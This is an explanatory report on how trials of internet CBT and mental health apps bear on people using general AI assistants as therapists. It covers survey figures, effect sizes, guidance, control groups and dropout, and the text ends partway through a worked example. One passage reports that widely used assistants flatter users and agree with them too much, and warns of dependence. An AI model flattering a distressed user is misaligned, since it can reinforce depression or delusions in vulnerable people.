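# What Digital Mental Health Trials Predict About General AI Assistants Used as Therapists

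## General assistants as emotional support, and how digital mental health trials measure outcomes

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that companies sell for any task. People use them to write emails and fix code, and some also tell them about panic attacks, breakups and sleepless nights. The companies did not build these products as treatments, but psychologists have run randomised trials of online treatments for about two decades. Most of these treatments are courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and change habits of thought and behaviour. CBT delivered through online lessons and exercises is called internet CBT. The trials show how much people gain from automated help, how soon they stop using it and how often they get worse. It is uncertain how far those results apply to people who use a general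 assistant for emotional support.

### How many people do this, and what they ask for

Estimates of how many adults use general AI assistants for emotional support range from about one in ten to one in three, and much of the difference seems to come from the wording of the survey question.

The low figure is from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, of whom 49% used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the 10% amounts to about one chatbot user in five. The share of adults who use chatbots for emotional support or advice was 20% among those under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they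 get emotional support* (2026).

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. Of all adults, 11% had looked up symptoms or a condition, 11% had asked for coping skills or advice, 10% had compared treatments, 7% had wanted help deciding whether to see a professional, and 9% had talked through personal concerns, as they might with a companion. This last group comes closest to using an assistant as a therapist, and its share is similar to Pew's 10%.

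Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a higher figure, 27% of US adult internet users, because its broader definition of "AI companion users" includes people who chat with AI to amuse themselves. Of these users, 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their mind with a chatbot in the past six months, and half agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. Those shares correspond to about 9% and 14% of online adults, respectively.

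The one-in-three figure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted in spring 2025 before a month-long randomised trial of AI conversations. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose products (68%), and 5% used apps designed for companionship. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that took part in the research, says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that these product shares cover only the people who reported such use, and that respondents could pick several products. So roughly 22% of the whole sample had used a general assistant in this way.

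The 33% is probably too high for emotional support alone, because the question combined three purposes. The respondents also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it may have been more enthusiastic about technology than the country as a whole, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have sought these interactions. On the other hand, the survey is more than a year old and use has been growing. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,000 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 31% of regular users (not of all adults) turned to these tools for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions.

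The growth in using chatbots for emotional support is clearest among young people. RAND surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that 19.2% had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

### An ordinary user of each kind of help

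In an unguided program, nobody reads what the user writes. For example, a woman with low mood finds an online depression course through a search engine, fills in a symptom questionnaire and gets access. Over the next eight weeks, she reads lessons on daily activity and negative thinking and does the exercises. Automatic emails remind her when she falls behind.

A man with similar symptoms gets the same lessons through his doctor. Once a week a trained guide reads his exercises and writes back. The guide also notices when he skips a lesson, and can phone him if his symptom scores jump. This is a guided program, which still needs less therapist involvement than conventional therapy (*The Clinical Effectiveness of Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Face-to-Face Therapist Support*). The software can be identical in both cases. Because guidance needs trained staff, who may not be available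 in a lockdown, Oehler, Scholze and colleagues (2021) compared people who used one online depression program, iFightDepression, with and without a guide in *Intervention Use and Symptom Change With Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*.

A user of a general assistant might be a 26-year-old who already has ChatGPT on his phone for work. One night, after an argument with his partner, he types three long paragraphs into it. It replies within seconds with sympathy and some suggestions, and he keeps going for half an hour. He comes back two days later, then not for a month, then every night for a week. Nobody checked whether he was depressed or at risk before he started, and nobody will measure whether he gets better.

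| | Unguided program | Guided program | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Fixed lessons, written in advance | The same lessons, plus a guide's comments | Text generated in reply to whatever the user types |
| Structure | Modules in a set order | Modules in a set order, with a person to keep up the pace | None, unless the user asks for it |
| Human contact | None about the treatment | Regular messages or calls | None |
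| Screening | Usually a questionnaire; trials often exclude people at high risk of suicide | The same, sometimes with an interview | None for symptoms or risk |
| Duration | Weeks, with an end | Weeks, with an end | Open-ended |
| Monitoring | Repeated questionnaires in trials, often little outside them | Questionnaires, and a person who reads them | Automated checks on messages at most |

Companies have published estimates of how many users show signs of acute distress, but these are based on what people type and cannot measure whether anyone recovers.

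### What the trials measure

Most of the trials rely on short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3. The total ranges from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. The GAD-7 is a similar questionnaire for anxiety, with seven questions and a total between 0 and 21. Because trials use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.

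Suppose 200 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 14 join a trial. Researchers randomly assign half to an online program and half to a waiting list. Eight weeks later, the program group averages 9.5 and the waiting-list group averages 11, with a standard deviation of 5.

Effect size = (11 − 9.5) / 5 = 0.30

That is a realistic number. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pooled 37 comparisons from 34 trials of unguided internet CBT for depression and found an effect of 0.31. (Papers write the effect size as d, or as g when they include a small correction for sample size.) If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 means that a random program user has about a 58% chance of having a lower score than a random person from the waiting list, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

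The program group in the example also improved by 4.5 points on its own starting score. That is a within-group effect of 0.90, three times the between-group effect. But the waiting-list group improved by 3 points without the program. People tend to join trials when they feel bad, and many would have felt better anyway. The gap between within-group and between-group effects varies from trial to trial. In *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders*, a trial with guided, unguided and waiting-list groups, the waiting-list group barely changed (d = 0.07), so within-group effects overstated the program's benefit only slightly. Surveys of AI users have no comparison group. When 77% of companion users in Elon University's survey say they often or sometimes feel better after a chat, we can't tell how many would have felt better without it.

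The choice of comparison group matters about as much as the choice of program. People in a waiting-list control get nothing during the trial and can have the program afterwards. This makes the control easier to outperform, since some of them may put off other efforts because they expect help later. In an active control, people get some other activity or support, such as general health information or a mood diary, and a program that outperforms a waiting list may not outperform these.

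Whether an intervention appears to work also depends on the scale used. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, the unguided version outperformed a waiting list on the GAD-7 and on a worry scale, but showed no significant benefit for depression or insomnia. A claim that an intervention works always means that it worked on a particular scale, at a particular week, against a particular alternative.

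The measured effect also depends on how a trial counts people who quit. Suppose 40 of the 100 people assigned to a program finish it and end up 3 points better than the waiting list, while the 60 who stop do no better than the waiting list. Counting only the finishers gives an effect of 3/5, or 0.60. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone as assigned, so the average advantage is 1.2 points and the effect is 0.24. The lower figure is the better forecast for someone about to start. The higher figure doesn't isolate the program's effect even on finishers, because they may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with.

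The literature often doesn't distinguish between quitting the program and quitting the study. Adherence is how much of the intended program a person uses. People drop out of the study when they don't complete the later questionnaires, even if they did every lesson. Statisticians then have to estimate the missing scores.

There are also two measures of harm, deterioration and adverse events, and a trial can record one without the other. Deterioration is a worsening of symptoms larger than measurement error would explain, so a one-point rise on the PHQ-9 would not qualify. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during the trial, such as a hospital admission or a suicide attempt, whether or not the program caused it.

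### When a trial result carries over

A trial measures how particular people fared after using a particular product a certain amount, compared with a particular alternative. Its result predicts what happens elsewhere only if the people, product, amount of use and alternative are all similar enough. With general assistants, each of these may differ too much.

Volunteers for a depression trial have decided to seek treatment, and researchers have checked that they meet the entry criteria. Assistant users are not screened, and they range from people who have had a bad day at work to people who are very unwell. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought help with mental health from it, as have almost half of those in severe psychological distress. In the KFF poll, uninsured adults were about twice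 as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% versus 14%).

An online course is the same for every participant in a trial and can stay the same for years. But an assistant's output depends on what each user types, and the company may replace the underlying model within months, so a trial of last year's model partly tests something people no longer use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion and personal disclosure, and the scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

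Amount of use is also hard to compare. A course has a set number of modules, so researchers can measure how much of it someone completed, but ChatGPT has no set length. Most people in the UK survey who had used AI for these purposes did so only occasionally, while a few did so every day, and the effects on the two groups probably differ.

The alternative may be the hardest of the four. A waiting-list comparison is about right if the assistant replaces nothing, but if it replaces a therapist, even a helpful assistant could leave the user worse off. There is evidence of both situations. In a poll for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 24% of users gave long waiting times as a reason. *One in seven use chatbots instead of contacting GP* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports a King's College London survey in which one in ten said they had used AI instead of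 seeing a trained mental health professional. KFF found that 42% of those who used AI for mental health followed up with a professional, but nobody knows how many of the rest would have seen one without AI.

### Two expectations

On one view, general assistants are a more conversational form of unguided self-help. Many books and websites already teach CBT techniques, and an assistant can explain them on request and fit them to the user's situation. People also use assistants for the same reasons they use online self-help, such as speed, privacy and cost. If unguided online lessons produce an effect of about 0.3, an assistant that can also answer questions should do at least as well, and might recover some of what a human guide adds. On this view, the trials give a good, perhaps cautious, first estimate of what to expect from assistants, which is a modest average benefit with many people quitting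 early. The potential reach is large because clinicians are scarce. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Powell (2026) reports a survey researcher's hope that chatbots may help make up for this shortage, provided their counsel is sound.

The opposing view is that an assistant is a different intervention, with different harms. Unlike a lesson on negative thinking, an assistant can flatter its user. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on what people approve of in short exchanges, although people then use them for months, and that widely used assistants tend to flatter and befriend users. In the Elon University survey, 35% said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Agreement can be the wrong response to somebody with depression or a delusion. Heavy use might also crowd out friends or lead to dependence. Researchers running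 program trials had little reason to look for these harms, so the low rates of harm they found would not show that assistants are safe. The US public tentatively leans towards this view. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 36% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% think the reverse and 33% are not sure.

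Both views could be right at once, and an average score would not show it. If 97 of 100 assistant users ended up 2 points better on the PHQ-9 than they otherwise would have, and 3 ended up 12 points worse, the average would still be a gain of about 1.6 points. That is the gain one would expect from the pooled trials of unguided programs.

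## Symptom improvement in trials of online programs, with and without a human guide

The pooled effect of about 0.3 for unguided programs is an average over thousands of people whose symptoms ranged from mild to severe. It does not show who gained most, or whether a human guide would have helped them more. A single trial usually has too few participants at each level of severity to answer these questions, so researchers have made more progress by analysing the original records of many trials together.

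### Pooling individual records

A conventional meta-analysis averages one result from each published trial, giving more weight to the more precise results. It can show whether severity matters only by comparing trials with sicker participants to trials with healthier ones. But those trials also differ in their programs, countries and recruitment methods, any of which could explain a difference in results.

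In an individual participant data meta-analysis, each trial team hands over a row of data for every participant, with the person's assigned group, starting score, age, sex and final score. Analysts can then take the people in a trial who started with mild symptoms, and compare those who got the program by chance with those who didn't. They do the same for people with severe symptoms, and combine the answers across trials. In simplified form, the calculation is:

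Final score = a + b × program + c × starting score + d × (program × starting score)

Here "program" is 1 for people in the program group and 0 for the controls. The term with c accounts for the fact that people who start out more depressed usually end up more depressed, whatever treatment they get. The interaction, d, shows whether the program works better for some people than for others. If d is zero, everyone can expect the same benefit.

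Karyotaki and colleagues analyzed the records of 3,876 adults from 13 trials of unguided internet CBT in *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in the Treatment of Depressive Symptoms* (2017). After treatment, the program groups had fewer depressive symptoms than the control groups, with an effect size of 0.27, or about 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. For every eight people who got a program, about one more responded to treatment than would have in a control group. None of the personal characteristics in the analysis changed the size of the benefit.

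### What a guide adds

The 2017 analysis left out guided programs. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) included both guided and unguided programs in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. They found 42 eligible trials and got records from 39 of them. They then removed people whose scores they couldn't convert to the PHQ-9, people with almost no symptoms, and one trial with very uneven dropout, which left 8,107 participants from 36 trials. The programs averaged eight sessions over about nine weeks. A program still counted as unguided if staff gave only technical help.

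Only five of the trials compared guided and unguided programs directly, so the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons. Guided programs beat usual care by 1.7 PHQ-9 points, and unguided programs beat it by 0.9. (Usual care is whatever people would ordinarily get, which might be antidepressants, visits to a doctor or very little.) The difference between those two numbers is an indirect estimate of what the guide adds:

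1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8 points

The network combines indirect estimates like this one with the direct comparisons. The table shows how many points lower the first treatment's scores were. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which are the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | End of program | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided v unguided | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.6) | 0.0 (−0.5 to 0.4) |
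| Guided v usual care | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.3) | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.7) | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) |
| Unguided v usual care | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Guided v waiting list | 3.3 (2.6 to 3.9) | No data | 1.1 (−0.3 to 2.4) |
| Unguided v waiting list | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) | No data | 1.1 (−0.2 to 2.3) |

Within trials, people in unguided programs did better than people in usual care. The raw averages make usual care look slightly better, with scores falling 5.4 points (from 15.2 to 9.8), compared with 5.0 points (from 14.2 to 9.2) in unguided programs. These averages are misleading because they mix people from different trials, and the usual-care groups started out more depressed.

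A guide's average contribution of 0.8 points is small on a 27-point scale, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the interval. The direct comparisons alone gave 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.6 in favour of guidance to 0.3 against it, so they don't rule out zero. The direct evidence is firmer for eating disorders. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled 12 comparisons from ten trials and found an effect of 0.26 in favour of guided self-help (0.13 to 0.39), with no sign of inconsistency between the trials.

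The benefit of a guide probably depends on what the guide does. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive behavioural stress-management app* compared students who could message a coach with students who couldn't, and found no significant difference in their results. Only 60.5% of the students with a coach used the chat even once in the seven weeks, and most of those chats were about organisational or technical matters. This is much less guidance than having someone read your exercises every week. Guides don't seem to need advanced qualifications. Most of those in the depression trials were psychology students, graduates or trained lay people, and Karyotaki and colleagues found no strong evidence that licensed therapists got better results.

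### Mild and severe depression

How much a guide helped depended mainly on how depressed people were at the start. Among people with PHQ-9 scores of 5 to 9, guided and unguided programs had about the same results. Above 9, guided programs did better, and the difference grew with severity. Karyotaki and colleagues illustrated this with four invented patients. Each number is again how many PHQ-9 points lower the patient would score with the first treatment.

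| Starting score | Patient | Unguided v usual care | Guided v usual care | Guided v unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Man, 65, in a relationship | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.4) | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.1) |
| 10 | Man, 55, in a relationship, employed | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | 1.3 (0.4 to 2.3) | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.2) |
| 14 | Woman, 41, single, employed | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.7) | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) |
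| 25 | Woman, 35, single, unemployed | 1.1 (0.1 to 2.2) | 3.3 (1.8 to 4.8) | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) |

The unguided program's benefit is about one point for all four patients, which fits the 2017 finding that no personal characteristic changed it. The guided program's advantage over usual care rises with severity, from 1.0 point to 3.3. So the software seems to help mildly and severely depressed people about equally, and the guide mostly helps people who are more depressed.

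The 65-year-old man with a score of 8 can expect to end up 1.2 points lower with an unguided program than with usual care. The best estimate is that adding a guide would not lower his score further, but the interval is wide, and a guide could still lower it by about another point.

For a woman who starts at 17, in the moderately severe range of 15 to 19, a straight line between the patients at 14 and 25 suggests that a guide would lower her final score by about 1.3 points. This estimate is rough because none of the four patients is in her range, and the two women used for it also differ in age and employment. The article also reports response rates, where a response means that the score falls by at least half, or to 8 or below for her. In the moderately severe group, 55% of people in guided programs responded, compared with 40% in unguided ones. The article gives this gap as 13 percentage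 points, but its figures differ by 15. Out of 100 people like her, about 15 more would respond with a guide. In the moderate group, with scores from 10 to about 15, the rates were 46% and 39%, so about 7 more out of 100 would respond.

One weakness in this evidence is that a German trial of 1,013 people, among the largest in the network, gave guides only to participants who scored above 9. It cannot show how a guide would have affected those with milder symptoms. The pattern is still plausible, because depression reduces energy and concentration, and a person who can barely get through a lesson has more use for someone who notices when they stop.

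If general assistants resemble unguided programs, this result is discouraging for the people who need help most. In these trials, the lack of a human guide reduced improvement most among people with severe symptoms, and almost half of the severely distressed adults in the survey Gawel reported had turned to AI for mental health support.

### A year later

The advantage of guidance had almost disappeared six months after people joined the trials and was zero at 12 months. The guided groups' lead over usual care shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5, while the unguided groups' lead shrank from 0.9 to 0.6. Many people recover from an episode of depression within a year with or without a program, so some narrowing is expected. Karyotaki and colleagues conclude that both kinds of program still beat the alternatives in the long run. That conclusion is generous at 12 months, because the interval for guided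 programs includes zero and the one for unguided programs ends at zero. Only eight trials reported results at each of these points, although they were large.

A much larger analysis, *Do the effects of internet-delivered cognitive-behavioral therapy (i-CBT) last after a year* (2024), pooled 154 trials with 45,335 participants and follow-ups of at least 12 months. The trials covered anxiety, insomnia and post-traumatic stress as well as depression. After a year or more, 52.3% of people in guided programs had a good outcome (remission, response or reliable improvement), compared with 38.6% in control groups, a difference of about 14 people per 100. Poor outcomes were slightly less common in guided programs (9.3%) than in control groups (10.8%).

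There were too few trials of unguided programs to calculate these percentages, so we don't know from this evidence how many people out of 100 are still better a year after using one. That figure would be the most useful for comparison with assistants. For unguided programs, the meta-analysis could only compare average scores. At follow-ups of 12 months or more, these programs had small advantages for anxiety and depression, with effect sizes between 0.09 and 0.16. With a standard deviation of 5, that is 0.5 to 0.8 PHQ-9 points, close to the 0.6 in the smaller network.

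A second calculation, based on changes between the start and month 12, gave unguided programs a much larger effect on depression, 0.51. The two methods should roughly agree, since random assignment should make starting scores similar, so perhaps they used different trials. The lower figures are the safer forecast, because the 2021 analysis supports them and 0.51 would be a larger benefit after a year than most trials show at the end of the program. Guided and unguided programs did not differ significantly where there were enough trials to compare them.

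### Mental health apps

The 2021 analysis excluded programs that ran only on smartphones. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 trials of apps and found an effect of 0.28 on depression and 0.26 on generalised anxiety. Only 14% of the apps came with human guidance, according to The Mental Elf's summary of the study, *Apps for depression and anxiety*, so this is mostly evidence about unguided use. The effect on depression is almost the same as for unguided internet CBT.

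Newer estimates are higher. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mental Health App RCTs*, whose publication Orygen announced in May 2025, found an effect of 0.43 across 92 app trials with 16,728 participants. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression* (2026) found an effect of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.64) in 17 trials with 2,821 participants. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (2025), which covers digital treatments in general, reports effects of 0.62 for depression and between 0.80 and 1.18 for anxiety disorders.

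These numbers mostly come from different selections of trials, so they don't show that apps have improved since 2024. The 17 trials in the 2026 estimate include 13 from an earlier meta-analysis, and all the participants had at least mild depression. But 43% of the 176 trials took convenience samples without selecting people for symptoms, according to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. People with few symptoms have little room to improve. When Linardon and colleagues looked only at apps aimed at depression, the effect rose to 0.38, within the interval of the 2026 estimate. They also found larger effects on depression for apps with chatbots, though only 5% of the apps had one.

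For a mixed group of users, 0.28 is a reasonable figure, and for people with definite depression it may be closer to 0.4. Assistant users are a mixed group, so the lower figure seems the better starting point. It is a short-term figure, since more than half of the 176 trials followed people for four weeks or less. The 169 trials in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) measured their main outcomes after six weeks on average.

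### How the comparison group changes the result

In the 2021 network meta-analysis, unguided programs lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.9 points more than usual care and 2.5 points more than a waiting list. The benefit of the same kind of program therefore looks almost three times as large when the control is a waiting list. With a standard deviation of 5, the effect sizes are about 0.2 and 0.5. The pooled effect of 0.3 combines the two, so it depends on how many trials used each control.

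About 60% of the 176 app trials compared the app with a waiting list or another inactive control, 23% with a placebo app and 11% with usual care. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (2026) found that 58% of studies of self-guided apps used only passive controls.

The gap is partly because usual care often includes real treatment, so it is harder to beat. But there is also evidence that being on a waiting list makes people do worse, in which case 2.5 points would probably overstate the benefit for someone with no alternative. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes a review by Mohr and colleagues in which treatments looked better against waiting lists than against no treatment. Neither control group got the treatment, and the main difference was that people on the waiting lists expected it later. They may put off seeking other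 help while they wait. They may also feel disappointed, or see themselves as patients who can't improve until their turn comes. Researchers call this a nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect.

The comparison isn't conclusive, because trials that use waiting lists may differ from other trials in other ways. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) accept that waiting lists inflate the results but say the exact causes are unclear. There is little doubt, though, that waiting lists are associated with larger effects. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* reports 4,281 meta-analyses, which used every reasonable combination of inclusion rules and statistical methods. Those based on waiting lists gave larger effects than those based on usual care or attention placebos.

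There is also little practical reason to make people wait for an app. Clinics have waiting lists because they have too few therapists, but an app can take everyone at once. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps* describes a planned trial of two apps that are popular in Norway. The control group will get a placebo app instead of a waiting list, both for this reason and because a waiting list may have a nocebo effect.

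Placebo apps are a harder comparison than a waiting list, because some of the benefit of any treatment comes from attention and the expectation of getting better. Cuijpers and colleagues earlier estimated that, in face-to-face supportive therapy for depression, almost a third of the improvement came from natural recovery and almost half from such general factors, leaving roughly a sixth for specific techniques. If the same holds online, an assistant that offers only attention and encouragement could produce a good part of the benefit that trials find against a waiting list, even without CBT techniques, but it would have trouble outperforming a placebo that offered the same attention.

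Someone who opens ChatGPT has not joined a waiting list. If they have no other help, the right comparison is probably between usual care and a waiting list, so an estimate of benefit based only on comparisons with waiting lists would be too high even for them.

### The quality of the trials

Control groups are one of several reasons to discount the published averages. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals, and weak methods can make a treatment look better than it is. Together, these problems are serious for face-to-face therapies. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* cites a meta-analysis of 325 comparisons in which the effect on depression was initially 0.63. It fell to 0.31 after the researchers removed waiting-list trials and trials with some risk of bias, and adjusted for missing publications.

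The estimated effect of unguided internet CBT shrinks less when researchers correct for bias. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* used trim and fill, which uses any lopsided pattern in the results to estimate which unfavourable trials are missing, then adds them back. This lowered the effect on depression from 0.31 to 0.23. Excluding trials at high risk of bias lowered it only to 0.28, and both corrections together gave 0.22 (0.14 to 0.31). These corrections did not remove the waiting-list trials, so the effect against usual care could be lower.

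The app trials have many weaknesses. Only 6% of the 176 trials met all five criteria in a standard check for bias. Kraiss and colleagues rated fewer than half of their trials as low-risk for bias from dropout, and a third did not clearly analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, found little sign that quality had improved. They scored the 176 trials, which dated from 2011 to 2023, on 20 indicators, and only three changed over time. Trials became more likely to be registered in advance, with the odds rising by about 27% a year, and more likely to report adverse events. The share of apps described as compatible with iPhones or Android phones fell. Fewer than one trial in five was a replication.

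When the researchers left out three unusually good early studies, they also found improvement in the handling of missing data and the use of intention-to-treat analysis, so trial quality looks a little better than the headline result suggests. The pooled app effect also held up when Linardon and colleagues removed the small trials and those at higher risk of bias. The average of 0.28 probably isn't an artefact of bad studies, but there are too few replications to give much assurance about any particular app.

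### Extra people improved per 100

An effect size of 0.28 means little to most people, but it can be converted into a number of people if one assumes how many would have improved anyway. Say that 20 out of 100 people in the control group improve enough to count as better. On a bell curve, the cut-off for being in the best 20% is 0.84 standard deviations above the average. An app with an effect of 0.28 moves everyone 0.28 standard deviations towards that cut-off:

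0.84 − 0.28 = 0.56

About 29% of a bell curve lies beyond 0.56, so 29 out of 100 app users improve instead of 20. Linardon and colleagues give the same result as a "number needed to treat" of 11.5, meaning that 11.5 people have to get the app for one more to improve, or 8.7 more per 100. For anxiety the figure is 12.4, or about 8 more per 100.

The estimate changes only a little with the assumed rate of improvement among controls, and depends more on the type of control group. If 40 of the 100 controls got better, 11 more people would improve with the app. If 20% of controls improve, about 5 more people per 100 would improve with an unguided program than with usual care, based on the effect of roughly 0.2 in the 2021 network meta-analysis. Compared with a waiting list, where the effect is 0.5, about 17 more would improve.

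## Uptake, adherence and dropout

Most of these estimates include everyone assigned to a program, even people who never opened it, so they depend on how much people use programs during trials. Most people use them far less outside trials.

### Four kinds of non-use

Someone assigned to an online program may never start it, quit partway, use it less than the designers intended, or stop answering the study's questionnaires. Articles often call any of these "dropout", although they have different causes and affect the results differently.

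Many people offered a digital treatment may never start it. *The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression* reports a fully remote trial in which 243 of the 420 people in the two app groups (57.9%) did not download their app. Uptake was higher for internet CBT in ordinary clinics. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* found that 73% of the people accepted for treatment started it.

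People who give up a program have opened it at least once, but others may keep using a program and still use too little of it. A woman might log in every week for two months but do only three of the eight lessons. Whether that is too little depends on the minimum, and most trials don't set one. *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions* (Elkes, Cro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 trials of self-guided programs. Only 24% gave participants instructions on how much to use the program, and 20% defined an "active user". The definitions ranged from viewing a quarter of the pages to finishing four of the five modules.

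Leaving a study is different from giving up the program it tests. The researcher Gunther Eysenbach distinguished between the two in 2005, according to *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior*, but researchers still use the terms for them inconsistently. In *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, "dropout" means not completing the program and "attrition" means loss to follow-up. In *The Effectiveness of Fully Automated Digital Interventions in Promoting Mental Well-Being*, "dropout" means not completing the research protocol. A dropout rate of 20% could therefore mean that a fifth of people stopped using the program or that a fifth didn't respond to follow-up.

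People may drop out of a program because it has already helped them enough. A man who learns to handle his panic attacks from the first two lessons, for example, may see no reason to do the other six.

### Rates in app trials

*Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps* (Liu, Torous and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, November 2025) pools 79 randomised trials and has the best recent figures. The table takes its rates and intervals from AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025), and its definitions from Psychiatric News Alert's *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025).

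| Measure | People counted | Pooled rate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Activated the app or logged in at least once | 92.4% | 48.4% to 99.4% |
| Adherence | Completed the minimum time or content the trial required | 61.8% | 53.2% to 69.7% |
| Attrition at the end of the program | Did not complete the questionnaires | 18.6% | 2.4% to 68.3% |
| Attrition at later follow-up | Did not complete the questionnaires | 28.4% | 3.0% to 83.7% |

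A prediction interval is the range in which the result of a new trial would probably fall. Three of the four intervals are so wide that the averages are a poor guide to any particular app. The one for adherence is surprisingly narrow and may be a confidence interval instead, which covers only the uncertainty about the average.

The adherence figure is probably too high. Only a quarter of the trials reported adherence, and Psychiatric News Alert notes that trials with low adherence may be underrepresented. Some trials also set a lenient minimum for adherence. In the 13 trials that required people to complete every module, 59% did. The rate was similar for internet CBT in routine care, where about 61% of patients completed all parts of the treatment.

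People dropped out of app groups more often than waiting lists. The risk ratio was 1.49, so a dropout rate of 18.6% in an app group would correspond to about 12.5% on a waiting list. The ratio varied widely between trials, with a prediction interval from 0.34 to 6.48. Dropout did not differ meaningfully between apps and other controls, such as placebo apps, according to ConsultantLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention*.

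*Effectiveness of a Mobile App Intervention for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, a trial with university students, suggests that people on a waiting list may stay in a study because they want to get the app. People in the app group already have it, so they lack this reason to stay. Dropout is also uneven in trials of therapy chatbots. In *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that at least a fifth of the people assigned to a chatbot left the study, a larger share than in the control groups.

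Liu and colleagues say that the 18.6% attrition in app trials is comparable to that in trials of face-to-face therapy (about 17%) and medication (15% to 30%). But this figure counts people who didn't answer questionnaires, and a larger share, about 38%, did not use the app as much as the trial required. Dropout from other digital programs also varies more than the comparison suggests. Study dropout mostly stayed below 20% in *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, but fully automated programs for mental well-being lost 37% of their participants on average, with a range from 0% to 85%.

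### How missing scores can make a program look better

Uneven dropout can make an ineffective program appear to help. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a program that has no effect and 100 to a waiting list. In each group, 60 people improve, with an average final PHQ-9 score of 8, while 40 stay depressed and average 15. The true average is 10.8 in both groups.

Now suppose that 30 of the 40 depressed people in the program group give up and ignore the final questionnaire, while only 10 of the 40 on the waiting list do so. The averages among people who answer are:

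Program: (60 × 8 + 10 × 15) / 70 = 9.0

Waiting list: (60 × 8 + 30 × 15) / 90 = 10.3

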